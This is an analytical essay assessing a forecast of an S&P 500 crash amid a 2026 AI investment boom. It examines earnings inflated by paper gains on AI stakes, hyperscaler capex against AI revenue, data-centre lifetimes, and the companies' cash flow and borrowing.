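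The comparison with earlier peaks is also less clear than it looks in the table. In January the fund company GMO (2026) argued that investors in October 1929 and March 2000 were paying record P/Es on exceptionally strong earnings. Klement and Reis put earnings at both peaks within the normal range. Both could be right, because profits grow over time and can set a record without being far above trend. But Klement and Reis compare a corrected figure for 2026 with uncorrected ones for the past. If earnings in 2000 were nearly one standard deviation above trend, and a deviation of that size affected the CAPE about as much then as it does now, the corrected CAPE for 2000 would be nearly 60.

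### Profits on paper

The companies' own accounts provide better evidence that profits in 2026 are inflated. Under the accounting rule ASU 2016-01, American companies must count changes in the value of many shares they own as profit or loss, even if they don't sell them. Amazon owns part of Anthropic. In February 2026 Anthropic raised money at about twice its previous valuation, so, as Lamont explains, Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion, though it received no cash.

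Wang (2026), in *The $69 Billion Mirage*, calculated that Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia reported $69.2 billion of "other income" for the first quarter, about 12% of all S&P 500 profits. The filings support his total. Alphabet (2026) reported $37.7 billion, Amazon (2026) $15.6 billion and Nvidia $15.9 billion. These figures include a few items besides gains on shares, but those gains alone come to nearly $70 billion. Not all of the gains came from stakes in private companies, since Nvidia also owns listed shares that probably rose in value.

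However, Wang's 12% is somewhat too high because he compares gains before tax with profits after tax. Alphabet states the after-tax effect of its gains, and the effect for Nvidia and Amazon can be estimated from the tax figures in their accounts.

| First quarter of 2026 | Gain before tax | Gain after tax | Net income | Gain as share of net income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $36.9bn | $28.7bn | $62.6bn | 46% |
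| Amazon | $16.8bn | About $13bn | $30.3bn | About 42% |
| Nvidia | $15.9bn | About $13bn | $58.3bn | About 22% |
| Total | Nearly $70bn | About $55bn | $151.2bn | About 36% |

On Wang's estimate that the whole index earns $575 billion in a quarter, $55 billion is just under 10%.

S&P 500 earnings per share rose 28.4% from a year earlier in that quarter, according to Axios' *Strong corporate earnings may not be what they appear* (2026). Without the after-tax gains, they would have risen about 16%. Ben Snider of Goldman Sachs also got 16% after removing several one-off items, including an $8 billion tax benefit at Meta, Interactive Brokers reported. Even Yardeni, an optimist, wrote that these items had significantly distorted the index's earnings. But 16% is still fast growth, and Snider added that fewer companies had missed forecasts than at any time in 25 years, apart from the reopening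 after the pandemic. Alphabet also recorded a $9.8 billion gain in the first quarter of 2025, so removing such gains from both years would leave growth at perhaps 18 or 19%.

The second quarter was more extreme. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Over 400% of GDP* that David Kelly, chief global strategist at JPMorgan Asset Management, found $150 billion of unrealized gains at two technology companies. Earnings per share rose 50% including those gains, but closer to 20% without them. Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of other income for that quarter, mostly from its investment in Anthropic. The other company was probably Alphabet, which owns shares in the rocket company SpaceX. Lamont had expected SpaceX's June share sale to lift Alphabet's profits.

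Some of the gains then reversed. Alphabet's other income in the third quarter was minus $8.2 billion, mainly because its SpaceX stake lost value, according to AlphaSense's *Alphabet Inc Earnings* (2026).

Paper gains still explain only a small part of Klement's earnings bubble. If companies paid tax on the second-quarter gains at about the same rate, the gains in the first half of 2026 added roughly $170 billion to profits. That is about 7% of the $2.3 trillion Wang uses for the index's yearly earnings, while the July correction removes 39%. The gains also have little effect on CAPE, which averages earnings over forty quarters. A 12% error in one quarter changes that average by less than 1%, but DSHR's Blog adds Wang's 12% to the whole corrected CAPE, raising it from 67.6 to 75.7.

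The gains matter more for how a crash would unfold. Lamont worries about a loop in which rising share prices raise reported profits, and investors then cite those profits to justify still higher prices. This could not have happened in 1929 or 1999, because the rule did not exist. The loop would also work in reverse if Anthropic had to raise money at a lower valuation. Amazon would report a loss, and the index's earnings would fall just as investors were becoming less willing to pay for them. Investors who read the accounts closely could ignore these gains and losses, but Lamont cites research on insurers showing that share prices overreact to them.

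### Prices compared with future profits

Shares look much cheaper relative to the profits analysts expect. On 4 December the index stood at 17.3 times the $421 per share in profits that analysts had forecast in late November for the next twelve months. *Nothing to see here*, a post by the fund manager Montinvest, puts the same ratio in early 2000 at 25, and at 55 for technology shares, compared with a recent 23 for technology.

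John Higgins, chief economic adviser at Capital Economics, argued in March 2026 that technology valuations had already deflated. Valuations can fall without a crash if expected profits rise faster than share prices. By June he was more worried, and told clients that a CAPE above 40 was one sign that the rally might be in its final, "blow-off" phase, according to Investing.com's *Stretched S&P 500 valuations may point to late-stage AI boom* (2026).

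Higgins also calculated how much of the S&P 500's rise since early 2023 came from investors paying a higher multiple of earnings. The share was just over two thirds using CAPE, but only about 13% using the earnings that analysts expect three years ahead, with the rest coming from higher expected earnings. The case that profits drove the rally therefore depends on believing those forecasts.

Higgins gave more weight to CAPE, partly because he doubted that the exceptional growth in earnings could last. He was also concerned about how much companies were spending on technology relative to the size of the economy, and how high share prices were relative to companies' net assets. Kelly's figures raise a similar concern without using profits. He put the value of all US corporate equity at over 400% of GDP in August, compared with 204% at the dot-com peak.

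Past profit forecasts also give reason for caution. *'Yet another way in which 2026 is looking like 1999'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Lamont's calculation that since 1985 analysts have predicted average earnings growth of about 13% a year, while companies have delivered about 7%. Over five years, that gap leaves profits 24% below forecast. Over one year the shortfall is only about 5%, so a forward P/E for the next twelve months is fairly reliable in ordinary times, but not when profits fall suddenly, as Klement expects.

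But companies have recently done better than that record. The economist Tobias Adrian (2026) told a European Central Bank conference in Sintra that profits had kept beating expectations, above all at companies linked to AI chips and leading models. He thought this was one reason the boom didn't look like a classic bubble so far. These profits are strong evidence against the idea that investors are paying for nothing, but weaker evidence against Klement, who accepts that the profits exist and doubts that they can last.

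### What the central banks found

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the financial system, shares some of Klement's concern about prices. In its July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, it wrote that valuations "have also become more stretched" and that a fall in AI shares could cause a sharp correction, according to AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks*. The committee also found that investors were using far more borrowed money to buy shares than in December (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). This borrowing raises the risk of the forced selling that Dalio described.

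Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, said the S&P 500's cyclically adjusted earnings yield "has fallen to levels not seen since the dot-com bubble", Young reported. This yield is 1 divided by CAPE, so at a CAPE of 41.0 a buyer gets $1 of average past earnings for every $41 invested, or 2.4%. Ten-year US government bonds were yielding almost 5% in September. If inflation averages the Fed's 2% target, that is nearly 3% after inflation, with much less risk. Shareholders also benefit when earnings grow, so shares can still return more than bonds, but this depends more on earnings growth than it did when bond yields were low.

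Neither the committee nor Bailey forecast a crash. *The AI boom* (Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues, 2026) came closer, concluding in August that a correction was likely whether or not investors were behaving rationally. The five economists who wrote it work at the European Central Bank but were giving their own views.

Their explanation for rational investors starts with the uncertainty about how much a new technology will earn. A shareholder can lose no more than the price of the share but could gain many times that, so uncertainty makes the shares more valuable. At this stage investors can protect themselves by owning many other things. As the whole economy adopts the technology, that protection disappears, because a failure would now hurt nearly every company at once. Investors then demand a higher return for the risk, so they pay less for the same profits, and share prices can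 fall even though the technology succeeds. If investors are overconfident instead, prices rise beyond what profits justify and can fall even more sharply when the confidence fades.

This supports Klement on the direction of prices, but not on the size or date of the fall. The economists say nobody can know the timing, and that valuations could be much higher in future even after a correction. They also say that, in the rational case, profits could grow fast enough to make up for the higher risk. Their historical examples, such as railways, electricity and the internet, are technologies whose shares boomed and then crashed, so they can't show how often a boom ends without a crash. Their comments on Europe partly support Klement's forecast of a general bear market, because euro-area shares are cheaper than American ones but have historically moved closely with them.

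### What 5,000 would require

If earnings and the P/E both fell by a fifth, the S&P 500 would fall 36%. From its close before Klement's October note, that would have taken it to about 4,940. Since the November sell-off, smaller falls would be enough to take the index to 5,000, about 17% in each from the close on 4 December.

Analysts' forecast of $421 for the next twelve months is close to a forecast for 2027, so it is a useful starting point for other combinations.

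| | Expected earnings per share | P/E | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | $421 | 17.3 | 7,297 |
| Only the P/E falls | $421 | 11.9 | 5,000 |
| Earnings fall 20%, P/E falls 14% | $337 | 14.8 | 5,000 |
| Only earnings fall, by 31% | $289 | 17.3 | 5,000 |

A P/E of 11.9 with profits intact is hard to imagine. Continuum expected the ratio to fall no lower than 16 even in an AI bust, which would also damage profits. A 31% fall in expected earnings with no drop in the P/E is almost as unlikely, because the two tend to fall together. If the index does reach 5,000, both will probably have fallen. For example, if profit margins returned from 13.9% to 11.0%, expected earnings would fall to about $333, and a P/E of 15 would then put the index at 5,000.

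Klement's forecast doesn't depend on the July correction. If earnings had fallen to 61% of their level in October and the multiple had stayed the same, the index would have dropped to about 4,700. His target of 5,000 is higher than that, even though he thinks the multiple is in a bubble too. The forecast is therefore much milder than his July diagnosis, and it could come true even if the 67.6 figure is badly wrong.

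## Can AI revenue repay the data centres?

The hyperscalers can justify building data centres only if AI revenue eventually covers the cost, and Klement calculated in his spring Financial Times article that it won't. His method is too harsh in one respect and too generous in others. The companies would roughly break even under fairer accounting, which is still a bad return on trillions of dollars. The revenue forecasts are the weakest part of the calculation because AI sales are growing very fast.

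### Klement's calculation

Klement used forecasts in which the five hyperscalers' capital spending grows 20% a year from 2025 to 2030 and their revenue grows 15%. He counted all revenue above the 2025 level as profit on the new data centres, ignoring costs such as electricity, staff and repairs, and still found a "highly negative" return for every company except Amazon. He wrote that to earn a 10% return, the companies would need $2 trillion to $5 trillion of revenue a year on top of the $1.5 trillion they take in now.

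Capex can grow faster than revenue without causing a loss, because the totals matter more than the growth rates. In 2025, the five hyperscalers' combined revenue was about $1.5 trillion, nearly four times their capex of about $400 billion. Revenue growth of 15% therefore adds $225 billion in the first year, while capex growth of 20% adds $80 billion. The table is a rough illustration based on these round numbers, not Klement's own calculation.

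| | Revenue above the 2025 level | Capex, if it grows 20% every year | Capex, if it jumps and then levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $225bn | $480bn | $800bn |
| 2027 | $484bn | $576bn | $1,000bn |
| 2028 | $781bn | $691bn | $1,000bn |
| 2029 | $1,124bn | $829bn | $1,000bn |
| 2030 | $1,517bn | $995bn | $1,000bn |
| Total | $4.1tn | $3.6tn | $4.8tn |

Capex ends at about $1 trillion in both columns, so both fit an average growth rate of 20% a year. But the extra revenue exceeds capex by about $0.6 trillion if capex rises smoothly, and falls short by $0.7 trillion if it jumps early. Klement uses the internal rate of return, which is the yearly rate of gain or loss, taking into account when money goes out and comes back. This is about +35% with the smooth rise and −21% with the early jump.

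The jump is much closer to what is happening. Ma reported that forecasters expect the hyperscalers to spend $800 billion in 2026, double the 2025 figure, and $1 trillion or more in 2027, and that many assume spending will stay above $1 trillion for several years. On those numbers, "highly negative" fairly describes the result of Klement's method.

The word "impossible" is harder to defend. In a later reply to a critic, Klement appears to measure the extra $2 trillion to $5 trillion in revenue from the 2025 level. Analysts already expect about $1.5 trillion of that by 2030. To reach the bottom of his range, revenue would have to grow about 18.5% a year instead of the 15% analysts expect, and forecasters often miss by that much. Reaching the top would take 34% a year, which would be extraordinary for companies of this size.

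Amazon's better result probably comes from its shops rather than from AI. Klement's method treats all the added retail revenue as profit from data centres, although Amazon has to buy the goods it sells and would have sold them anyway. To use invented numbers, if its shops sold $500 billion of goods in 2025 and sales grew 8% a year, they would add about $670 billion to the revenue column over five years. Without that money, the $4.1 trillion in the table would fall to less than $3.5 trillion, below capex on either path.

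The other four companies have a milder version of the same problem, since Microsoft would sell more software and Meta more advertising even if neither built another data centre. There is also an error in the other direction, because some of the capex replaces worn-out equipment that supports existing revenue and doesn't need to bring in anything extra.

### How long the equipment lasts

The best-known reply to Klement, *The impossible maths of the impossible maths* from the anonymous financial newsletter MarketStack, argues that five years is too short a period for judging buildings that will earn money for decades. A company that spends heavily at the start will nearly always show a loss if the calculation stops in 2030. To show that good years can follow bad ones, the post compares operating income with capex at three companies. At the chipmaker Micron, operating income went from −82% of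 capex in 2023 to +71% in 2025, and the ratio also improved at Tesla and Intel. The writer admits to choosing companies that recovered, so the examples prove only that recovery is possible.

Klement answered in the comments under the post that a data centre is really "a computer the size of a building". He divided its cost into three parts:

- about 40% for the AI chips, which last about three years
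- about 40% for the racks, with their memory and cabling, which last five
- 20% or less for the building and its cooling system, which last longer

For simplicity, Klement assumed that everything in a data centre lasts five years. If the building lasts 20 years, his own figures imply that a data centre loses about 22% of its cost each year, equivalent to an average life of four and a half years. His simplification therefore slightly understated the companies' annual costs.

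Other people's figures give somewhat longer lives. DSHR's Blog puts hardware at 60% of the cost rather than 80%, which raises the average to about five and a half years if each part lasts as long as Klement assumes. *The $4.4 Trillion Question* (Clapham, 2026) calculates the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt data centre using estimates by Duilio Ramallo, a fund manager at Boston Partners. Ramallo assumed that the owner borrows half the cost at 7% and pays $1.75 billion a year in interest, so the total cost must be about $50 billion. Clapham's depreciation of about $8 billion a year then implies an average life of just over six years.

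| Yearly cost of a one-gigawatt data centre | Clapham's lifetimes | Klement's lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | About $8bn | About $11bn |
| Electricity, maintenance and other running costs | $2.5bn | $2.5bn |
| Interest | $1.75bn | $1.75bn |
| Total | About $12.3bn | About $15.5bn |

Klement is therefore right that data centres wear out quickly, and five years is a reasonable average lifespan. But this doesn't fully answer MarketStack's objection, because Klement compares all spending up to 2030 with revenue up to 2030, and equipment bought in 2030 would still have four of its five years to run.

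A fairer calculation would charge each year only for the equipment used up that year. If capex jumps early, as in the last column of the first table, the hyperscalers would use up about $2.8 trillion of new equipment by the end of 2030, not $4.8 trillion. Klement left out running costs and interest, which on Clapham's figures come to about 8.5% of the purchase price a year, or $1.2 trillion over the period. Adding these brings the total cost to $4.0 trillion, against extra revenue of $4.1 trillion.

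So the hyperscalers would get their money back and almost nothing more, even assuming that the extra revenue brings no other costs, such as engineers' salaries or the goods Amazon sells. Shareholders would have done badly, since they could have earned nearly 5% on government bonds, but Klement's phrase "one of the largest destructions of shareholder value in history" now looks like an exaggeration.

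The chips' lifetimes depend on whether the boom continues. Klement pointed out that Nvidia launches a new generation of chips every 18 to 24 months, and said that older chips are then essentially worthless for work on the most advanced models. But they can still run smaller models, and in 2026 computing power was in short supply. Anthropic took a $5 billion charge in the third quarter because it needed more hardware than planned and paid a premium to get it at short notice, according to *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026). When demand is that strong, old chips probably keep earning for longer than three years. In a glut, customers would move to the newest and most efficient chips first, and the old ones could lose their value very quickly.

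Companies also have some freedom to choose the asset lifetimes they use in their accounts. Klement wrote that the usual period for Nvidia chips is three years, but that many companies are moving to four or five, which he considered damning. For a $50 billion data centre with $20 billion of chips, moving the chips from three years to five cuts their yearly depreciation charge from $6.7 billion to $4 billion and raises reported profit by the difference, without adding any cash. Dubach (2026), in *AI Capex Arms Race*, agrees that longer lifetimes overstate profits if servers lose their value sooner than assumed, but notes that the size of the effect is disputed.

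MarketStack also objected that nobody knows what AI computing will sell for in 2030, so forecasting a definite negative return is false precision. Klement conceded that the uncertainty is huge but said it could just as easily mean lower revenue. He added that he used analysts' forecasts because share prices presumably reflect them, so if the forecasts contradict each other, prices are wrong, whoever turns out to be right about AI.

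This is a good argument against the forecasts but a weaker one against share prices. Companies tell analysts what they plan to spend next year, while revenue in 2030 is largely guesswork, so the capex forecasts may have reflected the boom sooner than the revenue forecasts. Investors who expect more revenue than the analysts do can pay today's prices without contradicting themselves. That expectation goes against experience, though, because analysts' long-range profit forecasts have usually been too high.

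### How much revenue would be enough?

Estimates of the revenue AI needs are based on estimates of spending, and forecasters disagree about spending even for 2026, which is nearly over. Bloomberg Intelligence puts it at $713 billion and Ma at $800 billion. The most likely reason is that Bloomberg Intelligence counts only data centres, while Ma's figure seems to cover everything the hyperscalers build or buy, including Amazon's warehouses.

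The estimates also rose during the year. In March Dubach expected Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta to spend $610 billion to $665 billion. By August the investment newsletter *The Emperor's New Compute* put the same four at about $730 billion. Perkins of TS Lombard estimates that all American technology companies together spend about $1 trillion a year on AI, as 董 reported. The choice of estimate makes little difference to the return calculation, since using $713 billion for 2026 instead of $800 billion reduces the $0.7 trillion shortfall by less than $0.1 trillion.

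Which revenue is counted matters much more. According to Ma, Redwood of Capital Economics calculated that AI revenue from outside customers would have to rise tenfold by 2030 to justify the spending. Redwood leaves out what AI companies pay one another, because a dollar that moves from Amazon to Anthropic and back doesn't help repay the investment. Perkins cites studies that put the necessary revenue at $2.5 trillion to $3 trillion a year by 2030, about 14 times the current level. DSHR's Blog quotes two lower estimates, $2 trillion from the consultants Bain and $650 billion from JPMorgan. In *The 12x Bet on AI*, the investor Tunguz (2026) thought in March that a fivefold increase within five years would justify $575 billion of capex.

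| Source of estimate | Yearly revenue needed | Whose revenue | Growth needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klement | $2tn to $5tn more than in 2025 | Five hyperscalers, all business | 2.3 to 4.3 times by 2030 |
| Perkins | $2.5tn to $3tn | AI industry | About 14 times by 2030 |
| Bain | $2tn | AI industry | |
| Redwood | | AI sales to outside customers | 10 times by 2030 |
| JPMorgan | $650bn | AI industry | |
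| Tunguz | | Hyperscalers' AI sales | 5 times within five years |

The multiples are less alike than they look because the forecasters start from very different estimates of current AI revenue. Perkins' figures imply that the industry now takes in about $180 billion to $215 billion a year. Tunguz wrote that hyperscalers spend $12 for each dollar of AI revenue, which implies revenue of about $48 billion. *The Emperor's New Compute* counts only $25 billion to $30 billion of AI revenue as verifiable, and so finds that companies spend $28 for every dollar they earn. Its revenue figure is now badly out of date, since OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $27 billion in the third quarter alone.

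JPMorgan's estimate of $650 billion a year, for $5 trillion of investment over five years, is probably too low. At that rate, repaying the investment would take almost eight years even if running the data centres cost nothing, and by then their owners would have replaced the chips at least once. On Clapham's costs, $5 trillion of data centres need about $1.2 trillion a year to break even, or about $1.5 trillion on Klement's shorter lifetimes. Customers' payments must also cover the AI labs' research and staff, and some profit for everyone involved. A total of $2 trillion a year or a little more therefore seems about right, close to what Bain and Perkins' sources found.

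Clapham calculated that AI would have to replace more than 10 million knowledge workers for the data centres to earn even a modest return. Replacing 10 million workers who each cost $100,000 a year would save employers $1 trillion a year. Redwood thinks a tenfold rise in revenue would require much faster disruption than anyone has seen so far. But AI could also earn money from work that nobody does at present, in which case fewer jobs would be lost.

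### What customers are paying now

AI revenue is currently growing much faster than even the demanding estimates require. A tenfold rise over the four years to the end of 2030 would take growth of 78% a year, or about 15% a quarter. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, to $17 billion, more than 11 times its level a year earlier, Deutscher reported. OpenAI's rose nearly 50%, to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

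Growth is slowing, however. Anthropic's revenue had risen 144% in the second quarter. Its latest run rate, which turns recent sales into a yearly figure, was $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That is nine times the $9 billion of ten months earlier. But the company warns in its filing that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, 2026).

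OpenAI has already disappointed investors. *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that its annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, and that it had expected nearly 20% more. The report Deutscher cites attributed the shortfall to weaker demand from businesses and consumers, although a source told CNBC that OpenAI still considers the broader trends strong. That is about 25% above the third-quarter pace of $40 billion a year, so growth has slowed a lot but probably not below the 15% a quarter that Redwood's estimate requires. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents computing power to OpenAI, fell 12% on the day after the news. Investors reacted to a smaller increase as if it were a decline, as Perkins' theory of a slowdown would predict.

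The two labs' figures add up to $131 billion, but that total warrants caution. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic reports gross sales, which makes its revenue look larger than that of companies that report net sales. When a customer buys through a cloud company, gross sales include the part of the price that the cloud company keeps, which net sales leave out.

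Perkins also doubts the quality of the revenue. He says that about 80% of the labs' sales come from 1% of their customers, most of them loss-making AI start-ups that live on investors' money. The concentration by itself isn't alarming, because 1% can be a lot of customers. Anthropic has about 40 million small customers, according to the research firm Sacra, so 1% of its customers would be about 400,000 people and companies. About 11,900 customers each paid at least $100,000 over the past year, and together they provided 74% of sales, or $26.1 billion. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but 21% in the third quarter.

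If most of those 11,900 customers are start-ups rapidly spending investors' cash, the revenue could disappear when the funding does. Perkins cites a finding by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, that more than 55% of the investment in AI companies comes from other AI companies. The start-ups' funding, and therefore some of the labs' revenue, depends partly on the boom.

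Large, profitable businesses would be more reliable customers, but some have become careful about spending. Continuum Economics noted in June that companies such as Walmart and Uber had cut back their AI plans because of the cost. The economist Dan Davies, quoted on DSHR's Blog, thinks that companies telling their staff to use AI sparingly have shown that it won't replace people on a large scale. That goes too far, because companies also tell their staff to be sensible about air travel, and airlines still sell a lot of tickets. By Sacra's figures, Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, so any restraint has been slight so far.

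### The orders behind the building

The hyperscalers Microsoft, Oracle, Alphabet and Amazon had a combined backlog of about $2.1 trillion in signed customer orders, according to an analysis that DSHR's Blog quoted in July. OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for about half of it: 43% at Alphabet, 49% at Microsoft, 51% at Amazon and 54% at Oracle, where OpenAI alone owed roughly $300 billion.

If customers paid the whole backlog by 2030, it would cover about half of the $4.1 trillion of extra revenue that analysts expect. But many contracts run longer, and payment depends on whether customers have the money. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. That averages more than $100 billion a year, well above its current revenue. Some of the money will go to suppliers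 outside the five hyperscalers, such as Broadcom and SpaceX.

Anthropic can afford this if it keeps growing. PitchBook (2026), a company that collects data on private investments, calculated that Anthropic needs $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030 to justify its $965 billion valuation before it listed its shares. Revenue would have to grow about 44% to 54% a year from its October run rate. With that much revenue, Anthropic's computing bills would look manageable. If revenue stayed at around $100 billion, Anthropic would have to raise money from investors to pay its suppliers, or break its contracts.

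About half of the backlog depends on the same two companies' future sales, so it is not independent evidence that AI revenue will arrive. An analyst who adds those companies' expected growth to the hyperscalers' orders counts much of the same money twice.

### Cheap Chinese models

Chinese competitors could stop the labs from reaching those sales by forcing prices down. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AI companies typically charge by the token, a piece of text that a model processes. DSHR's Blog cites a comparison from the spring in which a million input tokens and a million output tokens cost $5.22 on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, $30 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and $35 on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The American models were better on most tests, but only slightly.

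Among the world's 20 most-used models, the Chinese ones processed 80% as many tokens as the American ones in May and 185% as many in June, according to figures from the economist Torsten Slok that the blog quotes. But the Chinese models charge about a sixth of the price, so 185% of the tokens would bring in only about a third as much money. The labs' sales also kept rising, with Anthropic's run rate going from $47 billion in late May to $81 billion in October. Several Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, have raised their prices, so the price gap may narrow.

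Low AI prices threaten the labs more than the data centres. An American company that switches from Claude to an open-weight model still needs computers to run it, and may rent them from Amazon or Microsoft. The hyperscalers lose if the work moves to data centres in China, or if a price war leaves the labs unable to pay for the capacity they have ordered. Dubach adds that falling prices may increase demand but leave less time for expensive hardware to earn back its cost. If a chip lasts three years, demand that arrives later won't help repay it.

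### If AI improves faster than analysts expect

Klement acknowledged that AI might bring in far more revenue than analysts forecast. The strongest reason to think it might is the speed of technical progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts sharply earlier. Every forecaster in the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab.

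Anthropic has similarly told investors in its share sale filing that its models will soon be able to accelerate AI development "dramatically", Deutscher reported.

A forecast of 15% yearly growth is hard to reconcile with such a world. If AI could do the work of top experts, the assumption that it replaces 10 million jobs would no longer seem outlandish, and employers would spend heavily on computing. The hyperscalers' revenue could then pass the bottom of Klement's range well before 2030, and his calculation would fail because its main input was wrong.

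But the forecast covers what AI can do and doesn't estimate how much its sellers can charge. Companies take time to reorganise their work, and several labs with equally good models could compete away most of the profit. Faster research would probably also produce better chips and more efficient models, so equipment from 2026 would become obsolete sooner. Investors could therefore lose money on the data centres even if AI transforms the economy as they expect.

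The AI Futures Project's forecast challenges Klement's because it puts the largest gains in AI ability in 2027 or 2028, when he expects the bubble to burst. If the project is right, his crash would have to begin while AI was improving faster than ever. That could still happen if funding ran out first, but investors would be much more willing to lend to an industry whose products were visibly replacing experts.

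### Why companies might overspend anyway

The BIS's 2026 *Annual Economic Report*, quoted on DSHR's Blog, offers a reason why companies might keep spending heavily on data centres despite poor expected returns. They may believe that only a few of them will dominate AI, so each spends more to improve its chances, and its rivals do the same. The extra spending does not in itself make the prize larger, so the industry's net gain shrinks and can turn negative.

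In a textbook contest, which is simpler than the real market, *n* companies compete for a market worth *V*, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. A company that spends *x* while its rivals spend *R* expects to gain *V*·*x*/(*x* + *R*) − *x*. It should keep spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when *V*·*R*/(*x* + *R*)² = 1. If all the companies reason this way, each spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*², and together they spend *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*.

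Two companies competing for a $5 trillion prize would spend $2.5 trillion between them, while five would spend $4 trillion. The three extra rivals therefore reduce the industry's combined profit by $1.5 trillion. If the market then turns out to be worth only $3 trillion, the five companies lose $1 trillion between them, even though each made a sensible decision given what it believed.

Alphabet's chief executive has described the choice in similar terms, saying that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting," according to the newsletter post *This Obviously is an AI Bubble. The Math Says So*. This may well be true for Alphabet alone, but if every hyperscaler acts on it, the result is the contest the BIS describes.

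Shortages can make the overspending worse. The BIS noted that scarce electricity, chips and grid equipment push companies to secure future capacity through long contracts, which leave them more exposed if demand falls short of expectations. Anthropic normally books its computing 12 to 18 months ahead, and it has paid a premium for late orders, which gives it a good reason to book even more next time.

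The contest supports Klement's case on returns but weakens his case for an early crash. If one company stops building while the others continue, it gives up its chance of winning, so poor returns may not persuade any of the five to stop first. The BIS described a different way a bust could happen, in which disappointing returns lead to "a sudden pullback in financing".

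## Can the companies keep paying for it?

Klement's forecast of an early crash depends on the hyperscalers running short of cash and affordable credit, which he said in October was already happening. Third-quarter results released later that month show that he was mostly right about the cash. He was wrong about the credit, at least for the largest companies, because even much higher interest rates would take only a small part of the cash their businesses produce. Some smaller companies that build with borrowed money are in more danger.

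### Where the cash went

Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have all been spending more on capex than their businesses bring in.

| | Period | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow | Capex plan for 2026 | Capex in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Third quarter | $42.3bn | $51.4bn | −$9.1bn | About $200bn | Perhaps $300bn |
| Meta | Third quarter | About $32.8bn | $34.9bn | −$2.1bn | $135bn to $145bn | |
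| Amazon | Year to September | $168.3bn | $210.7bn | −$42.4bn | About $220bn | Much more than in 2026 |
| Microsoft | Third quarter | | $45.2bn | Positive | About $170bn | |
| Oracle | | | | | About $70bn | |

*AI Debt Wave Implications* (2026), a blog post from the engineering association IEEE ComSoc, puts the five companies' 2026 capex at $800.5 billion. Subtracting the other four companies' plans leaves roughly $70 billion for Oracle.

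Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter of 2026 for the first time in the company's history, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *There isn’t just one AI bubble, strategist says*. It was $10.1 billion in the first quarter, according to the data site OpenCapital (2026), then fell to −$5.9 billion in the second and −$9.1 billion in the third.

Alphabet's third quarter was better than its negative free cash flow suggests. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, found that $17.4 billion of cash went into items such as inventory, tax payments and bills that customers had not yet paid. A year earlier, the same items had added $3.8 billion. Without this outflow, operating cash flow would have been $59.7 billion, enough to cover the quarter's capex with $8 billion left over. Some of the money will come back when customers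 pay. But Alphabet needs to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its capex plan for the year, so its operating cash flow will probably fall short of capex again.

Amazon has the largest gap, even though its operating cash flow grew 29% in the year to September (Amazon, 2026). Its spending on property and equipment grew much faster, by $94.8 billion.

Microsoft still has positive free cash flow, unlike its rivals, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). It also paid shareholders $10.2 billion in the quarter through dividends and share buybacks, according to its *FY27 Q1*. A company short of cash would normally cut those payments first.

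Klement's claim holds up for the group as a whole. IEEE ComSoc puts the five companies' combined operating cash flow for 2026 at $707.1 billion, $93 billion less than their capex. But James Reilly of Capital Economics wrote in September that the top hyperscalers' combined free cash flow would not turn negative until 2027, as Ma reported. Part of the difference may come from leases. Microsoft's capex, for example, includes leased equipment that it has received but will pay for over several years, while free cash flow deducts only what the company has already paid.

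### Who has to borrow?

In the third quarter, Alphabet raised about 4.5 times what it needed to cover its negative free cash flow, by selling $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares. In June it announced $84.8 billion of share sales, including $10 billion to the investment company Berkshire Hathaway, according to Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*.

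Alphabet is probably preparing for 2027. Gerut gives its expected capital spending for that year as $300 billion, which may be the company's figure or analysts'. Alphabet's businesses brought in about $180 billion over the past four quarters. If that grew by another 13%, as it did in the first nine months of 2026, it would still be almost $100 billion less than the expected spending.

In *Watching hyperscaler debt*, the Australian fund manager Roger Montgomery sees the hyperscalers' borrowing as part of a familiar pattern, citing research on companies that sell shares while prices are high, switch to debt once investors lose enthusiasm, and end up owing too much. Alphabet doesn't fit this pattern very well because it borrowed before its large share sale. Its total debt was already $97.9 billion at the end of March, more than five times the level a year earlier. Its managers may have thought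 the shares were expensive when they sold them, since the company had been buying shares back a year earlier. If so, the sale would be a worse sign for shareholders than for lenders.

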